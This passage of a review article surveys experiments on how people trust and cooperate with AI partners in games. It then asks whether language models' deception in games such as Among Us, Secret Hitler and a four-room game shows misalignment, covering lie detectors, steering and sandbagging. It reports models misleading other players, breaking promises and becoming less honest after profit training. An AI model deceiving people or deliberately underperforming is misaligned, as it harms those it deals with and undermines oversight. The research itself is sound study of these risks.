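| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

An average player would score about 14 per cent. Each agent played only 50 games, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is stronger than the best humans or clearly distinguish its performance from BRBot's. The difference between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than the margin of error.

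Diplodocus learned through self-play, like DORA, but with a penalty for departing from human moves, of the kind Cicero later used. Another agent, which began by imitating people and then trained without the penalty, became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In games among AI agents, this agent's average score was 15 per cent, compared with 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus. BRBot, which had learned the best responses to an imitation of human players, averaged 18 per cent.

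Like Cicero, Diplodocus used a range of penalty weights, λ, to predict other players and a low one to choose its own moves. After the first turn, its own λ was 0.0001, a thirtieth of Cicero's. It therefore needed a model of human conventions to predict people, but was penalized little for departing from those conventions itself.

Three expert players reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another called it very weak. The expert who praised it also said that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes wasted the goodwill its signals had earned.

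The same expert thought DORA did not account for people's vindictiveness. It seemed to play as if people would choose their strongest move even after it had attacked them. BRBot signalled friendship to everyone at once, which the expert considered no better than giving no signal.

### Who adapted to whom

The agents in these experiments did not learn from one game to the next, so any adjustment between games had to come from the people. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting. Some of the improvement may have come from general practice at Hanabi rather than from adjusting to a particular partner.

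In the games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, people do not seem to have adjusted much at first. With all three agents, they passed over the card that looked safest on the literal information and played one that looked about 7 percentage points riskier. This worked well with Full, where the cards they chose failed 14.4 per cent of the time and the safest-looking ones would have failed 22.5 per cent of the time. With Outer, the figures were 34.4 and 35.8 per cent, so the extra trust in its hints gained them almost nothing.

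People seem to have read all three agents' hints in much the same way, but only Full and Intentional used hints that way, because their programmers had designed them to fit human expectations. Participants had little chance to notice the difference, since the median participant played two games and the software chose the agent at random each time. The convention gap alone cannot show who adapted to whom, and Fukushima and colleagues suggest swapping partners to find out.

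At least one Diplomacy expert has described learning from an agent. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Markus Zijlstra, whom Diplodocus had won over with friendly supports before attacking him, describes several of the agent's habits that experienced players usually avoid. As Germany, normally a land power, it built mainly fleets and put all its effort into taking Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they thought a German navy was no threat. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

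When under attack, Zijlstra used to put his home centres first. He now pushes into areas that are easy to hold, chiefly Scandinavia and Iberia, and from the start he seeks alliances that will let him reach them. He says this helped him match the bot's results for a long time in one tournament.

Zijlstra still refuses to copy Diplodocus's full German opening, which depends on France staying friendly. Experienced players learn to wait and see who seems willing to cooperate before they commit. He suspects that he and other experts would score better on average if they played as Diplodocus did, but he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

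## How far people trust a partner they believe is an AI

A person may refuse to cooperate with an AI agent because she objects to AI partners whatever they do, because of something this particular agent did or wrote, or because playing with several such agents has taught her what to expect. To separate these reasons, researchers have to change one thing at a time. The label effect is how much telling people that their partner is an AI changes their choices when the partner's behaviour stays the same. A machine penalty is one kind of label effect. The conduct effect is how much the partner's behaviour changes people's choices when the label stays the same. The experience effect is how people's choices change over the rounds as they see results.

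Many comparisons mix the effect of believing a partner is an AI with the effect of how that partner behaves. People were more suspicious of Cicero's messages than of each other's, but Cicero also wrote differently from people. In the Hanabi experiment where people preferred a rule-based partner, they knew both partners were AI agents, so the preference must have come from how the agents played.

### When cooperation pays

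Several of these studies use a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator gets S. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) set R at 30 points, P at 17, T at 37 and S at 0. After every round, the game continued with probability δ.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so someone who always cooperates with this partner earns R/(1 − δ). Someone who defects from the start earns T once and P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well if

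δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 0.35. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8, so against a grim-trigger player, cooperating would earn an average of 150 points and defecting 105. If δ had been 0.2, cooperating would have earned 37.5 points and defecting about 41.

The condition shows only that cooperating can earn a player more than defecting. A player who expects her partner to defect whatever happens should defect too. If she doesn't know whether she faces a grim-trigger player or a constant defector, cooperating is better only if she thinks there is at least a 27 per cent chance that she faces the grim-trigger player. If her partner cooperates whatever she does, she can earn 37 points every round by defecting.

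An AI label could reduce cooperation for different reasons. A player might distrust the AI and expect it to defect, or she might expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Karpus and colleagues found the second pattern in 2021, in one-shot games without communication. People expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

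### A bot that lost its advantage

In the classic experiment on disclosure, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues' *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. About half played with another person and half with S++, a reinforcement-learning program. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a program and told the rest the opposite, so that they could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's real identity. Players could not send messages.

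People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot and 41 per cent with other people. The bot did better mainly because it kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed was a bot. Telling them that the real bot was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. By the end, people cooperated about as much with a partner they knew was a bot as with one they knew was human, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

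The label made no clear difference in the first round, but in the second and third, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot even when their partner had made the same moves. They seem to have started out almost as willing to cooperate with a bot as with a human, but responded less favourably to what it did. The gap did not close over 50 rounds. The researchers also advised another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

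The label also affected the bot's behaviour. S++ lowers its target payoff when its partner keeps defecting, and then becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a bot. If an agent learns during the game, some of the apparent effect of the label in later rounds may therefore be people's reaction to the agent's changed behaviour.

Later work found a similar loss of trust with language models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 3,552 people played classic games, including the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. People showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew their opponent was a language model. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people behave normally when they are merely unsure whether an AI is making their partner's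 decisions.

### What one chat changed

Anwar and Georgalos let people talk to the AI. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Most played with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew it. The model had no memory of earlier games. Some participants could not chat, some chatted once before each game, and some chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another person.

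| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One chat raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent, and further chats added almost nothing. The change came from the people, since GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90 per cent of games or more, with or without chat. People did so in 50 to 65 per cent of games without chat and 85 to 93 per cent when they could chat before every round. This fits the calculation above, in which cooperating is the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner is reasonably likely to cooperate, because a short chat can convince people of that.

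In an earlier experiment where people played each other for the same basic payoffs, cooperation was 11 points higher when they chatted before every round than when they chatted only once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the later chats to repair cooperation after someone defects. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so cooperation needed repair less often.

With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was borderline significant overall (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. There was no sign of a machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people.

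The abstract contrasts this result with the penalty found in earlier research, but the experiment can't show that chat removed a penalty, because it had no group of people playing each other without chat. In the earlier experiment, people without chat cooperated with each other in 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 49 per cent here. But players in that experiment saw, and were paid according to, signals that were wrong one time in ten, which made cooperation riskier.

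The comparison with human partners does not isolate the effect of the label either, because GPT-5.2 also cooperated more reliably than people did and wrote longer messages, often with explicit rules. The researchers also tested the groups in different cities, Lancaster for those that chatted with GPT-5.2 and Birmingham for the other two. Differences between the students in the two cities could explain an 8-point gap, though they are unlikely to explain a 35-point jump.

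### Unconditional cooperation or an untested threat

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people were following. Besides grim trigger, they considered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The table shows the estimated share of people using each strategy:

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
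|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

The paper concludes from the last two columns that people reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation is less clear (p = 0.062). After a single chat with the same AI, far more people seemed to follow grim trigger.

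Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same until someone defects. When people chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, only 16 per cent of rounds came after a defection. Anyone who would have retaliated had few chances to show it, so the results are consistent with unconditional cooperation but don't establish it.

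When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had usually defected first. This happened in more than 99 per cent of breakdowns without chat, 82 per cent after one chat and 95 per cent with chat before every round. Some people may have feared that GPT-5.2 was about to defect, and others may have wanted the extra 7 points.

### Singling out the AI in a group

In a two-player game, people can directly treat an AI worse than they would treat a person. This was much harder in the experiment by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, where 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot. Depending on the group, the bot always gave everything, always matched the group's previous average or always gave nothing. The researchers told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI.

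In each of ten rounds, four players each received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. If everyone puts in all their tokens, each player ends the round with 150. But a player gets back only 0.375 of each token she puts in, so she always earns more by keeping her tokens.

The label had no detectable effect on contributions. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, indicated that any difference was below 5 tokens, though the researchers had not planned this test before collecting the data. In a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards, people also cooperated about equally often whichever label the fourth player had carried.

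Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who gave what. They also couldn't give less to the AI without giving less to the two other people. Mutzner and colleagues think this lack of individual feedback explains why the label had so little effect. It would also explain why the bot's strategy made little difference. The result is therefore better evidence about groups where individual contributions are hidden than about attitudes to AI in general.

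In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points by choosing cells on a grid of possible splits. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. Nobody knew their own label, and everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds.

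Because no AI agent played, the partner's type could not affect the results, which makes this the cleanest of these tests of the label. In groups with both labels, the averages were:

| | Presented as human | Presented as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Share of rounds included in the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Payoff when included | 99.6p | 87.3p |

Players presented as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those presented as human. The researchers calculated that 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms and 29 per cent from being left out of deals more often. The gap also appeared when all three players agreed to the deal. It averaged 22p a round in groups where most players appeared to be human, and 12p where most appeared to be AI.

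The difference began with the opening offers. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players presented as AI also offered more to the "human" (3.2 points) than to the "AI" (2.6), as expected, since they did not know their own label.

These offers measure generosity and bargaining tactics more than trust. Players may have thought an AI would accept less or deserved less. They gained little by offering less: in two-player deals, they kept 5.4 points with an "AI" partner and 5.3 with a "human" one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

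### Who receives the AI's earnings

People may see no reason to be generous to a program that can't spend its winnings. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* with 78 participants in Osaka. A third bargained with each other and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For half of those who faced the AI, its points were worthless. In the other half, each participant had a 50 per cent chance that their pay would depend on what an AI agent had earned from someone else, so points given to the AI could become another person's pay.

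In each of ten rounds, two players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points. The first player made the first offer and, if the first two offers were refused, the third and last. Each refusal reduced the value of the first player's points to 60 per cent of what it had been and the second player's to 40 per cent.

If both players cared only about their own points, the first would offer the second just 16. In the last stage, the first player could claim all 100 points, so in the second stage she would accept 60 and leave the second player 40. Those 40 points would be worth 16 after the delay, so the second player should accept 16 at the start.

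People offered much more than that:

| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, earnings worthless | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, earnings may go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other. This machine penalty was small compared with how far both offers exceeded 16. The possibility that a human would benefit did not clearly make people more generous, but it made them less likely to refuse an unequal offer.

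GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40 points. A person could not gain by refusing, because even all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to her, so refusing was mainly a way to punish the proposer for an unfair offer. People apparently punished less when another person might lose points as a result.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. One group refused 18 times and the other three times, with only 26 people in each. Fu and colleagues report a simple test that treats every decision as independent, although each person made about five. A few people who refused repeatedly could account for much of the difference.

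Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the "AI" players were acting on behalf of a human. The gap in earnings in these groups was 14.8p a round, compared with 16.0p when the "AI" supposedly acted for itself. Neither this study nor the Osaka study found that a human beneficiary clearly raised people's offers. In Osaka, the beneficiary changed only how people responded to offers, so the two results may not conflict. A company that sends an AI to negotiate for it may therefore not get better opening offers just because the other side knows there are people behind it.

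### Learning what AI partners do

A one-shot game measures people's expectations and prejudices before the AI's behavior can change them. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a trust game played over several rounds, in three experiments with 975 people. A "selector" could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates a question and read their answers.

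In the mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots. The bots ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with no instructions on how to play. They were much more trustworthy than the people. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups.

The researchers did not reveal which candidates were bots in that experiment. Selectors chose humans in 45 per cent of rounds and bots in 41 per cent. The bots wrote longer messages, so choosing whoever wrote more would have picked a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds where one was available. Yet selectors expected about 13 points from humans and 14 from bots. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots.

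In the second experiment, some groups saw an icon showing who was a bot:

| Selector's choice, with bots disclosed | First two rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A bot | 36% | 54% |
| A human | 53% | 39% |
| Kept the points | 11% | 7% |

At first, selectors avoided the bots even though they expected at least as much from them as from humans (13.7 points compared with 12.1). Over time, they came to prefer the bots. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two experiments, that disclosure also helped people make better choices. With disclosure, selectors fell 2.7 points per round short of the best available choice, compared with 3.9 when the bots' identity was hidden.

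A third experiment, with 18 rounds, confirmed the reversal. In the groups without icons, selectors also came to choose bots more often than humans, by 50 to 41 per cent in the second half. Experience can partly make up for a missing label, but learning takes longer without one.

In the 2019 study, by contrast, 50 rounds did not narrow the gap. Participants in that study played with only one partner, so they could not compare bots with people. In the later study, selectors met both kinds and saw what each would have returned, and the bots were clearly more generous. In the group bargaining study, the "AI" players were people who presumably behaved much like everyone else, and the penalty did not clearly change over ten rounds. Experience seems to overcome the penalty when people can see that AI partners treat them better, but equal treatment may not be enough.

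People may also be slower to give up on an AI that lets them down. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that people in a repeated trust game trusted AI and humans about equally at first, but invested more in the AI as the game went on. They were also more willing to keep investing after the AI returned too little than after a human did.

Tan and colleagues explain this with a model in which people adjust their expectations by a fraction, called the learning rate, of the gap between what they expected and what they got. Suppose someone expects 15 points and receives none. With a learning rate of 0.4, her expectation falls to 9, but with a rate of 0.2 it falls only to 12. People had a lower learning rate for bad results from the AI than from humans. This patience helps if the failure was a one-off, but it hurts them if the AI keeps exploiting them.

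### Whether the trust was warranted

People trusted GPT-4o less than its behavior warranted. Even in the last round with icons, selectors expected 18.2 points from the bots, 1.8 fewer than the bots returned. They expected 13.4 from humans. Their early preference for human partners also lost them points, since bots returned about 7 points more than humans on average.

People's cooperation with GPT-5.2 was also well placed, since it defected first in at most about 4 per cent of games when they could chat with it. Anwar and Georgalos found that players followed through on 94 to 98 per cent of their offers to cooperate if the other player did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection.

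The figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all of these conditional offers and threats, although the paper presents this as a finding about its participants. When players could chat before every round, the setting that the figure for threats comes from, people made only about 14 of roughly 560. The result is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5.2 kept its promises and was more forgiving than it said it would be. It is little evidence of how often people kept their promises to the AI.

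People can also be wrong about an AI's abilities. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

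Both models chose 50, which a player might pick without thinking about the others. The students had overestimated the models, but this did not hurt their chances, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. The students always played against people first, so some of the drop from 29 to 23 may have come from having more time to think about the game. The models were already old when the study appeared, so the result is better evidence of what people expect from models than of how current models would play.

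In Osaka, people expected GPT-5.4 to make more generous opening offers than it did, whereas the selectors had expected too little from GPT-4o. People evidently have no consistent bias towards trusting AI too much or too little.

Most of the language models in these games were also given little reason to exploit anyone. GPT-4o received only the rules of the game and a made-up personality, and nobody had trained it to keep as many points as possible. Jiang and colleagues note that companies may deploy agents with other goals, and training for profit has already made AI negotiators less honest. The selectors in Jiang and colleagues' experiments could not track individual candidates, so they learned that bots in general return more than people. Someone who applied that lesson to a bot built to maximise its owner's profit could lose money.

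## What conduct in a game shows about alignment

An AI agent is aligned if it acts on the intentions and norms that its developers and users would endorse. Bluffing at poker is usually consistent with those norms, because the people who built the agent and the people who play against it all expect bluffs. Lying to a customer about the terms of a loan is not. Someone who sees an agent deceive in a game and concludes that it is misaligned is therefore relying on an argument with four steps:

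1. The agent deceived someone in the game.
2. The deception reflects a stable disposition, not chance or the wording of the prompt.
3. The disposition carries over to tasks outside the game.
4. In those tasks, deceiving people would breach norms that developers and users endorse.

Doubts about the steps compound. Someone who is certain of the first step, and 70 per cent confident in each of the other three given the ones before it, should be only 34 per cent confident in the conclusion.

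### Whether the agent deceived

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which nobody tells the players to deceive. The players are four different language models, with no people among them, and each chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to a player who is alone there, 1 point each to two players who share, and nothing to a larger group. In the fourth, the "death room", a player loses 1 point. One player is told which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The players can exchange messages before and while they choose.

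Eight models each played the informed role in 49 games. Casey and colleagues classed the informed player's behaviour as deceptive in 73 per cent of the 392 games. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes withholding information. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another player in 90 per cent of its games, which most people would call deceptive. Grok 4.6 usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that would send someone else there. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room or about what the player knew. If the definition required an explicit lie, the evidence for the first step would be much weaker.

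### Whether the deception reflects a stable disposition

All eight models played the same game against the same mix of opponents, so the range from 6 to 100 per cent must come from differences between the models, not from chance or circumstances.

When Casey and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling all the players that one of them knew the location of the death room, most of the models deceived less often. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90 per cent to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100 to 18 per cent. Only Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive at high rates. The researchers suspect that the other players pressed the informed one to come forward, which made silence harder. The number of games with explicit falsehoods rose from one to 42, and in nearly all of these the informed player denied knowing anything. Most of the models may have a stable readiness to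 exploit an advantage that nobody has noticed, which is narrower than a general readiness to deceive.

Permission to lie also affects how often agents break commitments. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what AI agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they did. Their actions did not match their statements 44 per cent of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had it. The mismatches without permission suggest that permission was not the only cause. Both figures measure broken commitments rather than lies, because they include honest changes of plan and threats that an agent did not carry out.

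A disposition can also disappear when a developer releases a new model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 classic games against each other and against fixed strategies. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated at rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. But the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive versions, while that of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent. Cooperation differs from honesty, but a finding about either may not hold for the next version.

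Many experiments give the model little choice, because the prompt assigns it the role of a deceiver. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues gave models an invented transcript of a game based on Secret Hitler. The model was the secret fascist leader, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, but even a model that rarely lies could do that if tested enough times. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and a model that lied only 10 per cent of the time would have a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30.

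These lies might come from a willingness to deceive for gain or from a willingness to play whatever part the user assigns, which most users want. The transcript included a law against lying, which counts against the idea that the models were just following the rules, though nobody enforced the law. A better test would separate the two explanations, for example with a task where the model would gain by deceiving but no one has given it a deceptive role.

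DeepRole, an agent built only to play Avalon, had a very stable disposition to mislead because its strategy did not change after training. But it could not deceive anyone in another task, since it could do nothing except play Avalon. A general language model can both play a werewolf in a game and answer a bank's customers, so it has other tasks in which it could deceive people.

### Whether it carries over to other tasks

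If the same disposition explained deception in games and in ordinary tasks, models that deceive well in games might score poorly on honesty tests. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models that played a three-dimensional version of *Among Us* with no human players. It compared each model's win rate as an impostor with its score on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. The correlation was −0.16, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a link.

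Win rates are also a poor measure of willingness to deceive, since every impostor has a reason to do so. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. Evidently, much of the win rate reflects general skill at the game.

Better evidence of a connection comes from changing a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. The researchers compared the model's activity when instructed to report truthfully with its activity when instructed to deflect. This gave a direction, **v**, that separated honest answers from dishonest ones.

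As the model writes, their method measures how far its current activity, **h**, points along **v**. Call this value ρ. If ρ is below a threshold, the method replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + (*s* − ρ)**v**

where *s* is a target value based on the honest answers. If ρ is above the threshold, **h** stays the same. The method therefore intervenes only where the activity looks dishonest.

With this adjustment, Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK rose from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. When the researchers applied the same direction to the impostors in a text version of *Among Us* played only by AI agents, their win rate fell from 51 to 5 per cent. Casey and colleagues applied the method to another model, Qwen3.6-27B, in the four-room game. At the strongest setting, its rate of deception fell from 86 per cent to zero.

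These results suggest that honesty about a past mistake and honesty in a game depend partly on the same internal features. They don't show that a model that deceives in games will also deceive at work without being pushed. Impostors may also have won less often partly because they played worse, since this adjustment reduced Llama's performance on general tests of ability.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Casey and colleagues expect this to make models hide less, so their figures would understate deception. But they point out that a model that sees the situation as a game may care less about the consequences of deceiving, which would have the opposite effect. Similarly, people's conduct in one game can be a poor guide to their conduct in a slightly different one. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites evidence that people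 become less generous in a game about sharing money when the rules also let them take some from the other player.

### What training on games changes

Training offers a more direct test of transfer, since researchers can compare the same model before and after. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, rewarding them mainly for winning. All the other players were AI agents. The 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against a larger model rose from 33 to 81 per cent on these games and from 39 to 54 per cent on three games it had not trained on.

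He and colleagues tested whether such training makes a model less honest, using AI-LieDar, a set of assistant conversations in which the model has a reason to hide bad news. False statements fell from 62 to 47 per cent, possibly because the trained agents learned to share information more openly and check each other's claims, which helps the majority side win. But when the researchers repeated the main training run, the model won only 38 per cent of the unfamiliar games, about the same as before training. The improvement in honesty may vary just as much between runs.

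Other kinds of training have had the opposite effect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training bargaining agents for profit made them less honest within the same kind of negotiation. Outside games, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on narrow sets of bad examples made them more dishonest in other situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

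Narrow training can also hurt cooperation. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that an agent trained only on competitive games did worse in a cooperative system of several AI agents than one trained on both competitive and cooperative games. This result concerns ability, not honesty. Together, these studies show that training on a narrow task can change conduct elsewhere, but the direction of the change seems to depend on what the training rewards. Training a model on a game that involves lying does not necessarily make it lie in other settings.

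### Whether lie detectors transfer

A deception detector that worked in both games and ordinary tasks would be useful, and would suggest that deception in the two has something in common. Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Researchers often score a probe by the probability that it ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

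*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on short role-play scenarios could detect other kinds of deception. The probe scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two tests involving insider trading, but only 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Selecting the most relevant parts of the model's internal activity raised the 0.71 to 0.88 and the 0.61 to 0.66. The study used a single model with 8 billion parameters.

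How well a lie detector transfers also depends on the kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user. A probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each. A detector built from one game is therefore unlikely to be enough.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that lying in Werewolf is tied to the assigned role. A probe could therefore score well by recognising that the model has the werewolf's instructions, whether or not it is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tried eight earlier probes on models playing characters at odds with the facts, and also reports failures involving role-play.

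*Telling FIBS* (2026) labels statements from *Among Us* games between AI agents by the speaker's side and, separately, by whether the speaker asserted something false, so that lying can be distinguished from role. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to instruct models to lie as crewmates to get 1,616 examples. Lies told on instruction may differ internally from lies a model chooses to tell. The data also exclude statements that mislead without being false.

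*The Secret Agenda* provides limited evidence about transfer. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most of the internal features an automated system had labelled as related to deception stayed inactive while the models lied about their role. Turning more than 100 of these features up or down did not stop the lies. In a separate insider-trading task, unlabelled features did separate two groups of responses.

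But those groups were responses that made the illegal trade and responses that refused, not lies and honest answers. The features that best separated them concerned subjects such as securities regulation and trade execution, so these features may have tracked the topic. The researchers also did not test a detector trained in one setting on the other. The paper's title calls current safety tools blind, but Herbster and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is the automatic labels rather than every method that uses a model's internal activity.

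### Whether the deception would breach anyone's norms

When the rules of Werewolf require a player to lie, the lie breaks nobody's norms. But Cicero's false excuses in Diplomacy went against its developers' stated goal of honesty, even though other players might have tolerated them.

The four-room game is harder to judge. The prompt told all the players to maximise their score and told the informed player that its knowledge was secret. A user who wrote those instructions might well expect the model to keep quiet. But the informed player did not need to deceive anyone to score well. If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, the four players earn 6 points in total, compared with 5 if one player enters it and the others each have a food room to themselves. The informed player could get the maximum of 2 points in either case. It was alone in a food room in 91 per cent of games, with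 little difference between honest and deceptive behaviour.

Sending another player into a harmful room for little or no gain is hard to defend as loyalty to the user. But honesty sometimes put the model at a disadvantage. At the strongest setting of the honesty adjustment, Qwen3.6-27B was alone in a food room in only 27 per cent of games, down from 80 per cent. Casey and colleagues attribute this partly to faster opponents who believed its warnings and acted before it could claim a room.

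Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on tasks where the norm is clear. Huang, Sun and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios for *DeceptionBench*, in areas such as finance, healthcare and education. In one, a salesperson must decide whether to conceal a product's defect. Some versions of each prompt add a reward or a threat, and they found that these pressures increased deception. In the longest version, another AI model keeps rewriting the prompt until the tested model deceives or a limit is reached. This measures how easily a model can be pushed into deceiving, not how often it deceives without pressure. Many of the prompts also assign a role, so they share one of the weaknesses of games.

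### Whether honest play shows an honest agent

Honesty in a game may not show alignment either, because the agent may be bad at lying. In one of Ahn and colleagues' games, a small Qwen model answered a false report of its death with "I am James, I am the Imposter". It revealed its role by mistake while trying to defend itself, and a more capable version might not reveal it.

An agent may also be honest without being cooperative. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that, in a game about contributing to a shared fund, Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time but deceived the other AI players in 0.9 per cent of cases. Qwen never cooperated in the basic version of the game and broke 13.3 per cent of its 143 explicit promises.

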